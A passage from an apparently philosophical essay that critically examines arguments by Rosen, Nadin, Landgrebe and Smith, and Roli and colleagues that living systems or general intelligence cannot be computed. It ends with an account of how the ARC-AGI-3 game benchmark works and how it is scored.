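Louie called this argument "null and void". He objected that it contradicted something Rosen had proved, and that Chu and Ho had used a wrong definition of a mechanism (Rosen's term for the class of systems that includes machines) and misdrawn one of Rosen's diagrams. Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, replied that a correct counterexample to a theorem shows that the proof contains a mistake, so citing the proof cannot refute the counterexample. Their argument needed only the half of the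 definition that Louie accepts, and it did not depend on the diagram, which in any case matched Rosen's. These are good answers to Louie's objections, but they don't establish the argument itself, which Chu and Ho acknowledge is not a formal proof.

Chu and Ho made a more rigorous argument in a second paper that year, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007). Rosen's proof assumes that one can describe a mechanism either by sorting its states according to measurements or by combining descriptions of its parts, and that the two methods mirror each other exactly. Chu and Ho argue that the methods never match in this way for a system with a finite number of states. The proof also assumes that each mechanism has a largest model that contains everything anyone could know about it, but they argue that this model leaves out the kind of block diagram Rosen relied on.

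If Chu and Ho are right, finite machines also lack this match, so lacking it cannot distinguish organisms from finite machines. This would invalidate Rosen's proof, provided that Chu and Ho have translated his definitions correctly, which is hard to be sure of because he wrote so obscurely. His conclusion could still be true, so it still matters whether anyone can write a program that satisfies his equations.

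### A program that satisfies the equations

Mossio and colleagues wrote one in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. In this notation the same expression can be a function, an input or an output. It can express everything that a Turing machine can compute, and the programming language LISP is a working version of it. With B in place of β, Rosen's equations become:

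f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives an equation with only f and A in it:

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

In other words, f must be a fixed point of a certain rule, which means that the rule leaves f unchanged. For example, 6 is a fixed point of the rule "halve it and add 3". The lambda calculus has a standard method for finding a fixed point of any rule. Mossio and colleagues used this method to find f, then obtained B and Φ from f.

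When a computer runs this f, it expands f into a longer expression that begins with another f, expands that one, and so on forever. This is Rosen's regress, but a program that never halts is still a program, with a finite text and mechanical steps. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Rosen's argument may be correct if "computable" covers only procedures that always finish, but they reply that a useful theory of computation has to include programs that sometimes run forever. An operating system, for example, has no last step, yet it would be strange to call it uncomputable for that reason.

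The weakness of their solution is that f never delivers any products. It is easy to write a solution in which f does, if we can choose the food. Let f be a program that returns its input, Φ a program that always returns f, and A, the food, a program that always returns Φ. Then f(A) is A, so B is the same program as A. Φ(B) is f, and B(f) is Φ. All three equations hold, and every step finishes at once. The equations are so weak that they can be satisfied even by a metabolism that leaves its food unchanged, which would be useless to a cell.

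The argument from impredicativity also fails. Mossio and colleagues point out that Rosen's functions refer to one another, which is recursion, but not to the whole collection of functions they belong to, as an impredicative definition would. Even if they did, they could still be computable. "The tallest player in the team" is an impredicative definition, yet a program can easily find that player from a list of heights. Jean-Yves Girard's System F is an impredicative logical system, and researchers have used it as a basis for designing programming languages. Chemero and Turvey had argued that impredicativity implies uncomputability, but in 2008 they accepted that the one does not necessarily imply the other.

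Rosen's defenders can still appeal to his distinction between a simulation and a model. A simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, whereas a model must also have causes arranged like those of the system. In *Rosen's (M,R) System as an X-Machine*, Palmer, Williams and Gatherer (2016) compare simulation to weather forecasting and modelling to rocketry, in which engineers claim to understand everything that affects the rocket's path. In a computer, the processor carries out every operation, and f and Φ are only data it operates on.

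Mossio and colleagues agree that a computer cannot be a model of closure in Rosen's strict sense, because the only efficient cause in a Turing machine is its reading head, and nobody has built one that makes its own reading head. But this standard seems too strict. Taken literally, it would also mean that a computer cannot model a workshop with two lathes, because the workshop has two efficient causes and the computer has only one, a difference that has nothing to do with life or computability.

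### Later versions of the model

Palmer and colleagues report that Cárdenas and colleagues found the lambda-calculus version lacking in 2010, and that there has been much debate about the two roles of B, which is both the material for new enzymes and the catalyst that produces Φ. A formula that does not distinguish these roles may well describe the biology poorly. That would be a reason to write better equations, but it would not make Rosen's equations uncomputable.

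Programmers have also tried to run the model. For example, *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes a computer implementation of a simple metabolism-repair system. According to Palmer and colleagues, Louie has judged several such programs to be simulations rather than models, and some of the programmers agree.

Palmer and colleagues looked for a type of machine that would meet Rosen's objection. They began with a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states in response to inputs. It failed because a catalyst in Rosen's loop is both a product of the system and a trigger for its next step, so they could not separate states from inputs. Adding a memory didn't help. They then gave each component its own small machine and let the machines exchange messages. Each machine responds only to messages from the others, but all the messages come from within the group,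 so the group drives itself.

This is a natural way to describe a cell, where many molecules act at once. But Palmer and colleagues go too far in calling it the only formal machine architecture that can represent Rosen's system. A single computer can imitate a group of small machines by running them in turn, so running them in parallel adds speed but not a new kind of computation. Palmer and colleagues also had to split B and f into separate catalysts and ingredients, and let chance decide which of the two a reaction produces. They admit that some readers may consider this a fatal flaw.

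*Closing the Loop* (2024) applies similar machines to a related model of the cell. It also says that other writers have often misrepresented Rosen's claim, and notes that Rosen himself studied his systems as sequential machines in the 1960s.

Another approach adds time to the model. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that closure makes sense only as a process in which parts act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. They think such a process can become anticipatory as it unfolds, and they make this a condition for agency.

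Adding time also removes the apparent paradox. If today's enzymes make tomorrow's repair machinery, and that machinery makes the next day's enzymes, nothing has to exist before its own maker. A program can simulate this sequence step by step if it has a rule for each step. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their version as a network of probabilities that depends on its own history, with rules that can change as the system develops. Finding the right rules for a real cell would be a very hard problem in biology, but it would not be the logical barrier that Rosen claimed to have found.

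Recent papers still disagree about Rosen's result. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) treats the lambda-calculus solution as the beginning of a rigorous theory of his ideas. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) also describes closure as a fixed point. But *Life as Plasmas* (2026) repeats the claim that impredicativity prevents an organism from being broken down into separate functions, and its account of closure does not answer the objections of Mossio and colleagues.

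### Three separate claims

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate three claims: that living things have closure, that closure has no computable model, and that no artefact could have closure.

Living things have closure in the everyday sense, since cells make their enzymes using other enzymes they have made. It is less certain that they have it in Rosen's exact sense. No one has shown that real cells meet his condition that each metabolism fixes a single repair function, and the small chemical network of Letelier and colleagues does not meet it. Mossio and colleagues also find his replication step biologically implausible. It takes the metabolism as its raw material, but cells don't build DNA or RNA out of enzymes. Even the everyday claim needs qualifying, because human enzymes depend on vitamins that people have to eat, although a defender could count these as food.

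The claim that closure has no computable model is false if it means that no program can satisfy Rosen's equations. It is true if a model must build its own hardware, but then it follows from that definition of a model and doesn't reveal a limit on computation. Mossio and colleagues think organisms might still be uncomputable for another reason, which is that cells are turbulent physical systems whose behaviour may depend on differences too small for any discrete calculation to capture. They say there is no full formal argument for this, and such an argument would have nothing to do with closure.

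The claim that no artefact could have closure does not follow from either of the others, and not all of Rosen's defenders make it. Louie replied to Chu and Ho that Rosen never said artificial life was impossible, only that life was not computable. Chu and Ho agree that Rosen's results probably don't apply to artificial life made from chemicals. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. If chemists managed it, the cell would be an artefact with closure. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take a similar position on consciousness in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They deny that computation alone can produce it and tie it to metabolism, but leave open the possibility of a conscious artificial system.

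Existing computers do lack closure. Three programs could write one another in a circle, but they would still depend on hardware that people make and repair, as a neural network's weights do. Robots that take up parts to repair themselves depend less on people, but they still don't manufacture the parts. The lack of closure is a real difference between a computer and a bacterium, but it comes from how people build computers. Rosen's mathematics does not show that every machine must be built that way.

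## Nadin's claim that living things are undecidable and machines are not

Mihai Nadin considers Rosen's idea of complexity the closest to his own, but he draws the line between organisms and machines differently. For Rosen, a system is complex if no computable model captures it completely. Nadin calls a system G-complex if no description of it can be both complete and free of contradiction, a test he takes from the logician Kurt Gödel.

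### A threshold with life above it

Nadin (2014), in *G-Complexity, Quantum Computation and Anticipatory Processes*, defines a G-complex system as one that is undecidable. He places every living thing above this threshold and everything physical, including every computer, below it. Things below the threshold can be simple or complicated, but there are no degrees above it, so a bacterium is exactly as G-complex as a person.

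Nadin also claims that G-complex systems generate more information than they receive from their surroundings, that nobody can copy them exactly, and that measurements capture only part of them. A doctor who records a patient's temperature and heart rate after surgery, for example, learns about only part of the patient's health. Most importantly for machines, Nadin holds that G-complex systems adapt and anticipate, while physical systems only react.

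Nadin uses "adaptation" more narrowly than usual, to mean something an organism does during its life that involves the future. *E. coli* adapts in the usual sense when it resets its receptors after finding food, without anticipating anything.

Nadin concludes that computers cannot simulate living things, because descriptions of living things are "intractable" however much computing power is available. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when solving it would take too long, which is different from being undecidable, but Nadin treats intractability as a consequence of undecidability. He also submitted his conclusion for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, but as an axiom, which is assumed rather than proved.

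### From undecidable statements to undecidable things

A formal theory has axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers undecided, meaning that the theory can prove neither the statement nor its negation.

Gödel constructed a statement that is true exactly when the theory contains no proof of it. If the theory proved this statement, the statement would be false. So a theory that proves only truths cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true. Such a theory cannot prove the statement's negation either, because the negation is false.

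Gödel's theorem concerns one statement in one theory, while the halting problem concerns a whole class of questions, but the two are related. If a theory proved only truths and settled every question about halting, a program could solve the halting problem by searching the theory's proofs for the answer to each question.

A bacterium has no axioms and proves nothing, so Nadin needs an argument for extending undecidability from statements to things. In his 2009 paper, he quotes Gödel's view that mathematical objects exist independently of us, much as physical objects do, and takes this to justify applying Gödel's theorem to the world. He then divides the world into a physical part that we can describe completely and a living part that we can't. He doubts that Gödel would have endorsed this division, and calls the procedure "at least suggestive". Five years later he wrote that the step from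 descriptions to existence was justified, but he didn't explain why, and he called his diagram of the threshold "more an illustrative than a formal argument".

Gödel's view of mathematical objects creates a problem for Nadin. If numbers exist independently of us, they are what the incomplete theories describe, so they should be above the threshold, yet they are not alive. Which statements are undecided also depends on the theory. A mathematician can add an undecided statement as a new axiom without changing the numbers. The enlarged theory then proves that statement, although it leaves others undecided.

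Gödel's theorem gives no reason to separate biology from physics. Biology may well never have a complete theory, as a defender of Nadin's claim could say, but a consistent formal theory of physics that includes the arithmetic of whole numbers is also incomplete.

### Undecidability in programs and in physics

Computers don't belong below the threshold either. In *Machine intelligence*, Nadin (2018) calls the Turing machine a decidable entity and writes that computation in non-living things is decidable, including "the infinite loop problem". But the infinite loop problem is the halting problem, which is undecidable. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that any question about what a program computes is also undecidable, unless the answer is the same for every program. For instance, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever gives the answer 7.

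One could defend Nadin by pointing out that real computers have limited memory. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, we could find out which by waiting. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

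This defence also applies to organisms if a cell has only a finite number of distinguishable states. Questions about a computer's future are undecidable if we idealise it by giving it unlimited memory. If we instead insist that the computer is finite, Nadin needs a reason to treat the cell differently.

Simple rules can produce undecidability. In the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970, every square on an endless grid is on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that these rules are enough to compute any future state, including the movements of "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. But people have shown how to build computers out of such patterns, so no procedure can determine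 for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Physical models can be undecidable too. Christopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving in three dimensions can carry out any computation, because the digits of its position can store data. Suppose a particle's position along one direction is 0.1011 in binary. Doubling that number and dropping the whole part gives 0.011, so a particle that moves there has shifted every digit one place, as a tape shifts under a Turing machine's reading head. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether a program halts, which no general procedure can determine, even if we know exactly where the particle starts.

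Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about quantum materials in 2015. Some materials have a spectral gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to raise them out of their lowest energy state. The three showed that no procedure can determine for every model of a material whether it has a gap.

These models are idealised, since a real particle's position doesn't store endless exact digits and the spectral gap result is about infinitely large materials. Still, they belong to physics, which Nadin says we can describe completely and consistently. In 2018 he admitted that these two words may be "a bit too sharp" and that the threshold is probably less clear-cut than we might wish, but he considered it beyond question that non-living things are decidable.

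Undecidability could be important to life without being unique to it. *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* repeats the finding that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. It also gives the limits of formal systems as a possible reason why artificial systems don't yet behave as richly as natural ones. Another is that we don't yet understand how nature changes itself.

### Whether living things escape the halting problem

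Nadin also argues that people and all other forms of life are not subject to the halting problem because they would halt. He says an organism understands what it is doing and stops when it has achieved what it wants or finds that it cannot.

This confuses stopping with knowing whether something else will stop. A program written to stop after an hour always halts, but it doesn't solve the halting problem. People would escape the problem only if they could determine, for every program, whether it halts.

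There is no evidence that living things can always tell whether a program will halt. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for more than 250 years without finding out whether this program would halt. They could stop working whenever they liked, but stopping didn't tell them whether the program would.

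Organisms don't always stop when they are making no progress. Army ants that have lost the main trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion.

### Neural networks as "convergence machines"

In his 2018 paper, Nadin mainly criticizes deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He calls such a network a convergence machine because training repeatedly reduces the difference between its output and a target people have chosen. He compares this to engineers adjusting an engine until it runs efficiently. Living things, he argues, have targets that keep changing, and they manage with little data because they grasp what the data mean, whereas neural networks are "closed to meaning".

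Nadin declines to set limits on what machines can achieve, expects to be amazed by their achievements, and accepts that automated play in games such as chess is far better than human play. He writes that nobody could have objected if the founders of AI had described their aim as automating tasks associated with intelligence. An impressive feat by a machine therefore does not by itself refute him.

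His reasons for denying intelligence to these machines are weaker. He says that chess and Go are decidable, which is true because each has a finite number of positions. But this is a property of the games. Human grandmasters play them too, and Nadin does not conclude that grandmasters are decidable.

Similarly, even if training converges on fixed weights, a program using those weights may not settle down when it runs. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model connected to an external memory can simulate any Turing machine. Questions about the long-term behaviour of such a system are therefore undecidable in general, even though its weights never change.

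Nadin also cites an online estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took about 110 megawatt-hours of energy, which he equates to more than 500 years of a person learning the game. If the estimate is right, people learn Go far more efficiently than the program did, but this difference of degree doesn't support his threshold, which requires a difference in kind.

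One part of Nadin's paper could be used to defend machines. He says that a standard Turing machine cannot model a computation that receives new input as it runs, because all its input is on the tape from the start. Through such interaction, he writes, "Meaning becomes part of the computation". Ordinary computers receive new input as they run, and so does a language model in a harness. So by Nadin's own account, a neural network in a harness need not be closed to meaning.

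The company DeepMind had named protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its working shape, as a future target for its networks. Nadin replied that if neural networks could explain protein folding, so could a hammer. He argued that folding is an anticipatory process of living things, and that no fold ever repeats. But in the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues had unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and watched it regain its working shape with no cell present. Later, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them.

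Nadin could reply that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein reaches it. That distinction is fair, but AlphaFold still makes a prediction that a hammer cannot.

In *Intelligence at any price?*, Nadin (2023) returned to the assumption that thinking is possible without life, which he says has been part of AI from its beginnings. In the abstract, he calls attempts to combine neural networks with explicit symbols encouraging. He leaves open whether artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is a moving target.

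### A circuit that runs ahead of another

The claim that physical systems only react doesn't depend on Gödel, so it needs a separate test. Nadin (2015), in *Anticipation and Creation*, says that anticipation does not fit into the framework of physics, and gives this formula for an anticipatory system:

x(t) = f(x(t − 1), x(t), x(t + 1))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, so its present state depends on its past, present and future states. Taken literally, the formula does not distinguish living things from stones, because it also describes a stone sliding across smooth ice. If the stone moves at 2 metres per second and is now at 6 metres, it was at 4 metres one second ago and will be at 8 metres one second from now. Its present position is always the average of all three. Nadin would exclude the stone for reasons that are not in the formula, since he means possible future states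 and requires anticipation to show itself in action.

Henning Voss described a much more interesting case in 2000, which physicists call anticipating synchronisation. It involves two systems, a leader x and a follower y, which obey the same law F:

dx/dt = F(x)

dy/dt = F(y) + K(x(t) − y(t − T))

The leader obeys the law alone. The follower obeys the same law, with a correction based on the difference between the leader's present state, x(t), and the follower's own state a time T ago, y(t − T). K sets how strongly the follower responds to this difference.

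Suppose the follower is exactly T ahead of the leader, so that y(t) = x(t + T). Then y(t − T) = x(t), and the correction is zero. The follower's rate of change is the leader's at time t + T, which is F(x(t + T)), or F(y(t)). Therefore y(t) = x(t + T) is a solution of the second equation.

The correction adjusts the follower until its past state matches the leader's present state. Since both obey the same law, the follower's present state then matches the leader's future state. This can work even when the leader is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in its state grow quickly and make long forecasts impossible.

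For the follower to stay ahead, small errors have to shrink. If e is the gap between y(t) and x(t + T), and the law F on its own makes small gaps grow at a constant rate a, then:

de/dt = a·e(t) − K·e(t − T)

In this simplest case, errors can die out only if T is less than 1/a and K is in a suitable range above a. For example, if a is 0.5 per second, the follower can't stay 2 seconds or more ahead, whatever K is, because with a delay that long the corrections come too late.

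S. Sivaprakasam and colleagues demonstrated the effect experimentally with chaotic semiconductor lasers in 2001, and Voss did so with electronic circuits the following year. No information travels back from the future. The follower can anticipate only what follows from the shared law and the leader's present state, much as *E. coli* prepares for maltose only because maltose has usually followed lactose. If somebody unexpectedly disturbs the leader, the follower's forecast is wrong and it has to catch up again.

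In the circuit, the voltages change while the law governing them, the delay and the strength of the correction stay fixed. The experimenter chose the goal of keeping the follower ahead of the leader, and supplied the predictive model by building the follower to obey the same law as the leader. Losing synchronization does the follower no harm.

Nadin could therefore reply that the circuit doesn't anticipate, because living things anticipate in order to stay alive and nothing is at stake for the circuit. He could add that it doesn't act on its forecast. An engineer could easily fix that by connecting the follower to a motor that moves a fragile part out of the way before the leader reaches a dangerous voltage. The circuit would still have nothing at stake, but that objection is different from the claim that physical systems only respond to what has already happened.

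### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, a Belgian researcher who worked on the mathematics of anticipation, distinguished two kinds. In weak anticipation, a system uses a model to predict events, as in Rosen's definition. In strong anticipation, the future state is part of the system's own dynamics, without a separate prediction. One of Dubois's examples is the equation:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t + 1))

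The next state appears on both sides, so it seems to depend on itself. But simple algebra turns this into an ordinary rule:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t)/(1 + a·x(t))

If a is 4 and x(t) is 0.5, the next state is 2/3. Putting 2/3 back into the right-hand side of the first equation gives 4 × 0.5 × 1/3, which is 2/3 again. A pocket calculator can compute every step, so machines are capable of strong anticipation in this sense.

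Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey have used anticipating synchronisation as an example of strong anticipation, because the follower never makes a forecast and then uses it. One could object that the follower is itself a model of the leader, since it obeys the same law, which would make its anticipation weak. Whichever label is correct, a non-living system can anticipate. The weather-forecasting thermostat is a clearer case of weak anticipation, and there is evidence that some neural networks also plan ahead. Researchers still dispute whether anticipation also requires that the system benefit from it, which is a question about the meaning of the word as much as about physics.

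### Can engineers build what they cannot model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a related conclusion without Nadin's threshold in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. In their sense, a complex system changes the way its parts interact, keeps developing new kinds of behaviour, and behaves differently depending on context. They hold that no mathematical model can describe such a system well enough for engineers to reproduce its abilities in a computer, and they conclude that a machine with general intelligence equal to ours is impossible.

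This argument is better than Nadin's because it concerns the accuracy of models and doesn't require a bacterium to be undecidable. It is also consistent with machines being excellent at narrower tasks.

But people often produce things they cannot model. Shepherds who knew nothing about neurons bred dogs that can manage a flock. They kept the dogs that did well and bred from them. Natural selection produced the human brain without any model. Training a neural network is a similar search, in which the developers need a way to measure success but don't need to understand the solution. The network also doesn't have to resemble a brain to match what a brain does, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

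Landgrebe and Smith have an answer to this, because they apply their argument to human behaviour as well as to the brain. A network learns from examples, so it is reliable only when new cases resemble the old ones. Human conversation keeps changing and can take any direction, so no collection of past conversations is representative of future ones. Natural selection had an advantage because it tested brains in the real world over millions of years.

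How closely new cases must resemble old ones is a question for experiments, and the results so far don't favour Landgrebe and Smith. In a 2025 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a language model, then picked which one was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time, though no one had modelled the judges' brains or the conversations they were about to have. The chats were short, however, and fooling a judge is not the same as having general intelligence.

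## Unlisted uses of an engine block, and games without instructions

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a neural network is unreliable when a new case is unlike the ones it learned from. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the stronger claim that no algorithm can discover a truly new use for an object, while every organism, even a bacterium, can do something of the kind. An object's uses are examples of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object or situation lets a particular agent do. A chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler.

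### The argument from the engine block

An engine block is the heavy metal casting that holds a car's cylinders. Roli and colleagues point out that it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinder bores, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. They argue from this example as follows:

- Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance, because they depend on the goals, abilities and circumstances of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
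- Nobody can deduce one use from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that the block holds down papers tells us nothing about its corners.
- An algorithm works by deduction from a set of categories that it starts with, which they call its ontology. It can combine these categories but cannot add to them.
- An algorithm therefore cannot find a new use unless that use was already implicit in its ontology.

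They conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable, and that no computer will ever have fully general intelligence. Unlike Rosen's argument, theirs does not depend on considering only programs that halt, because they also count programs that run forever as algorithms.

They accept that a planning program could find the coconut use if it were given the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they think the programmers would then have supplied the discovery.

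Roli and colleagues argue that having a body does not help either. Suppose a robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. Moving at random, it bumps into the block and registers something hard and sharp. It may also push the block to the left. It has no way of knowing that only the hardness matters for its task. Opening a coconut may take several steps, and the early ones don't bring the robot measurably closer to success, so it cannot tell whether it is making progress. They think the robot could succeed only by luck.

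They trace the problem to a lack of goals. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so nothing around it counts as an opportunity.

### Listing, generating and choosing

Roli and colleagues are right that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, but a procedure can produce things that nobody has listed. A few rules of grammar can generate any number of English sentences, including ones no one has ever written. A program that printed every string of 100 characters that a keyboard with 30 keys can type would eventually print "crack the coconut on a corner of the engine block", along with every other use that can be described in 100 characters. But it would print about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings in total, nearly all of them gibberish, so the hard part is choosing the good ones.

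Roli and colleagues can answer that such a program never leaves the space of strings that its alphabet defines. They call this kind of novelty combinatorial and don't regard it as true novelty. But DNA has used the same four letters for billions of years, and they consider the evolution of life the best example of true novelty. Presumably they would say that the effect of a stretch of DNA depends on the cell and its surroundings, which the four letters don't determine. This is correct, but the same is true of a program that controls a robot. The program may have a fixed set of commands for the arm, but what happens when the arm brings a coconut down on a steel corner also depends on the coconut.

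Being unable to list the uses of an engine block also does not make finding them uncomputable. A problem can be uncomputable only if it is exactly defined, as the halting problem is. According to Roli and colleagues, the uses do not form a well-defined set. If so, finding them is not an exact problem that a Turing machine could fail to solve. At most, they have shown that nobody could prove that a program finds every use, which nobody could prove of a person either.

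Roli and colleagues acknowledge that programmers don't write out a neural network's categories, but they say that the algorithm, the training and the measure of success supply them implicitly. On this reading, whatever a program finds was implicit in it all along, so no discovery by a program could count against the argument. By the same standard, a woman who knows that steel is hard and that coconuts break discovers nothing when she puts the two facts together. Roli and colleagues also concede that observation alone may never distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent, but they prefer their account because they think it explains more.

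To make the argument work, its defenders would have to name something an organism does that no program with the same senses and experience could do, and say beforehand what counts as implicit. Their critics have to produce a program that finds a use or goal that was in neither its instructions nor its training data, much faster than a random search would.

### Small worlds and large ones

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend the argument from objects to problems of every kind. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules define the pieces, the moves and the aim. In a large world, such as a forest, a hiker who hears a rustle has to recognise that the rustle matters and the colour of her bootlaces doesn't before she can reason about what to do. This step, which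 Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realisation, turns a vague situation into a definite problem.

They hold that algorithms cannot take this step, because an algorithm exists in a small world by definition. They argue that nobody can say in advance which features of a large world might turn out to be relevant, and that the relevant features of different situations have nothing in common, so no general rule can pick them out. They also argue that any formal procedure would lead to a regress. A program needs a limited set of options to search for a solution, but choosing that set is another problem that needs its own limited set, and so on.

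Jaeger and colleagues' description of bacteria suggests how the regress can end. A bacterium swims towards food and away from toxins because ancestors that responded to these chemicals survived. It never has to choose among all the features of its surroundings, since it has receptors for only a few. Jaeger and colleagues call such responses evolved habits and count them as basic relevance realisation. If inheritance can end the regress in this way, training could do the same for a neural network.

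Organisms have no general solution to the problem of relevance either. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach this leads them to the sea, but near a town it may lead them to a road. The turtles fail because the situation is unlike those their ancestors faced, just as critics say neural networks fail in situations unlike their training data.

Jaeger and colleagues have another reason for thinking relevance realisation is not computable. An organism's goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another, and they regard this circular dependence as impredicative. But the programs that satisfy Rosen's equations show that circular dependence can be computable.

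An organism's most basic goal, to stay alive, comes from the way it maintains itself, whereas people give machines their goals. Jaeger and colleagues infer from this that a machine never even encounters the problem of relevance. But a machine might be able to work out what matters for reaching a goal even if all its goals come from people, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Teapots, surfboards and bent wire

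Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured creativity by asking people to name unusual uses for everyday things such as bricks. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots' best.

This is weak evidence of discovery, because people have published lists of unusual uses for decades, and the model's training data, which covers much of the internet, probably includes many of them. Asking a current model about engine blocks would give no better evidence, because the coconut example has been online since 2022.

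A question is harder to answer from memory when the obvious answer is wrong. In another study from 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked which object would help someone draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which goes with a compass, and a teapot, which has a round base. Adults and children aged three to seven chose the useful object in such problems more often than any of the language models did, although GPT-4 came fairly close.

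That year, Yufei Tian and colleagues also assembled more than 1,600 everyday problems, many of which required using things in unintended ways. People did well on familiar problems and less well when they lacked specialised knowledge. The models attempted a wider range, but often suggested physically impossible steps.

A robot finds out whether a step is possible by trying it. In 2023, Mengdi Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write plans and code for robots. A four-legged robot pushed a surfboard across the gap between two sofas and walked over it, and a robotic arm used a hammer to pull a carton of milk within reach. Nobody told the robots which object to use. However, the researchers described the objects to the model and supplied the robots' basic movements, so they had already decided much of what was relevant. The text that language models learn from also often describes planks laid across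 gaps.

All these tests used models far weaker than those of 2026, so the failures are poor evidence of what machines can do now. The successes are hard to interpret because of the training data.

It is also hard to tell whether an animal has invented something. Roli and colleagues cite New Caledonian crows as improvisers. The most famous of these, Betty, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook in 2002 and used it to lift a small bucket of food. This looked like invention until Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that crows caught in the wild commonly bend the twigs they use as tools. Betty may have been applying an old habit to a new material. A proper test of discovery requires objects and rules that the subject has never encountered.

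### How a game without instructions works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, created a set of such games called ARC-AGI-3 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. An AI model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

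There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones used to test companies' models, and 55 that the foundation keeps for a competition. The designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They made the private games harder than the public ones and based them mostly on different rules.

A player has to start by experimenting. If a key moves only one shape, that shape probably represents the player. If the shape stops whenever it touches grey, grey cells are probably walls. The goal is harder to discover because the screen doesn't show it. The first level is deliberately easy, so a player may finish it almost by accident and then work out what ended it. Later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones.

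One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra played it in a harness that let the model write and run programs. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for the rules of combat and another to model the patrols. A further program compared the model's predictions with what happened on the grid.

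To get past a patrol, a player has to plan for where the patrol will be. Astra's programs did this, so together they fit the wording of Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system. Astra had to work out the patrols' rules by playing, whereas the follower in Voss's circuit was designed to obey the leader's law.

### Counting moves against people

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent on exploring. For each level that an AI system completes:

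level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is the median number of actions among those who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number completed it. The foundation limits how much credit a system can get for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result.

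Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and total 15. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level. A system takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and 40 on the third, and never finishes the fourth. It scores 100 per cent on each of the first two levels, 25 per cent on the third and zero on the last two. Its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25)/15, or 25 per cent. The overall result is the average over all games.

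The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all. The baseline also leaves out people who gave up on a level, so it describes the more successful players.

### From half a per cent to 99.9

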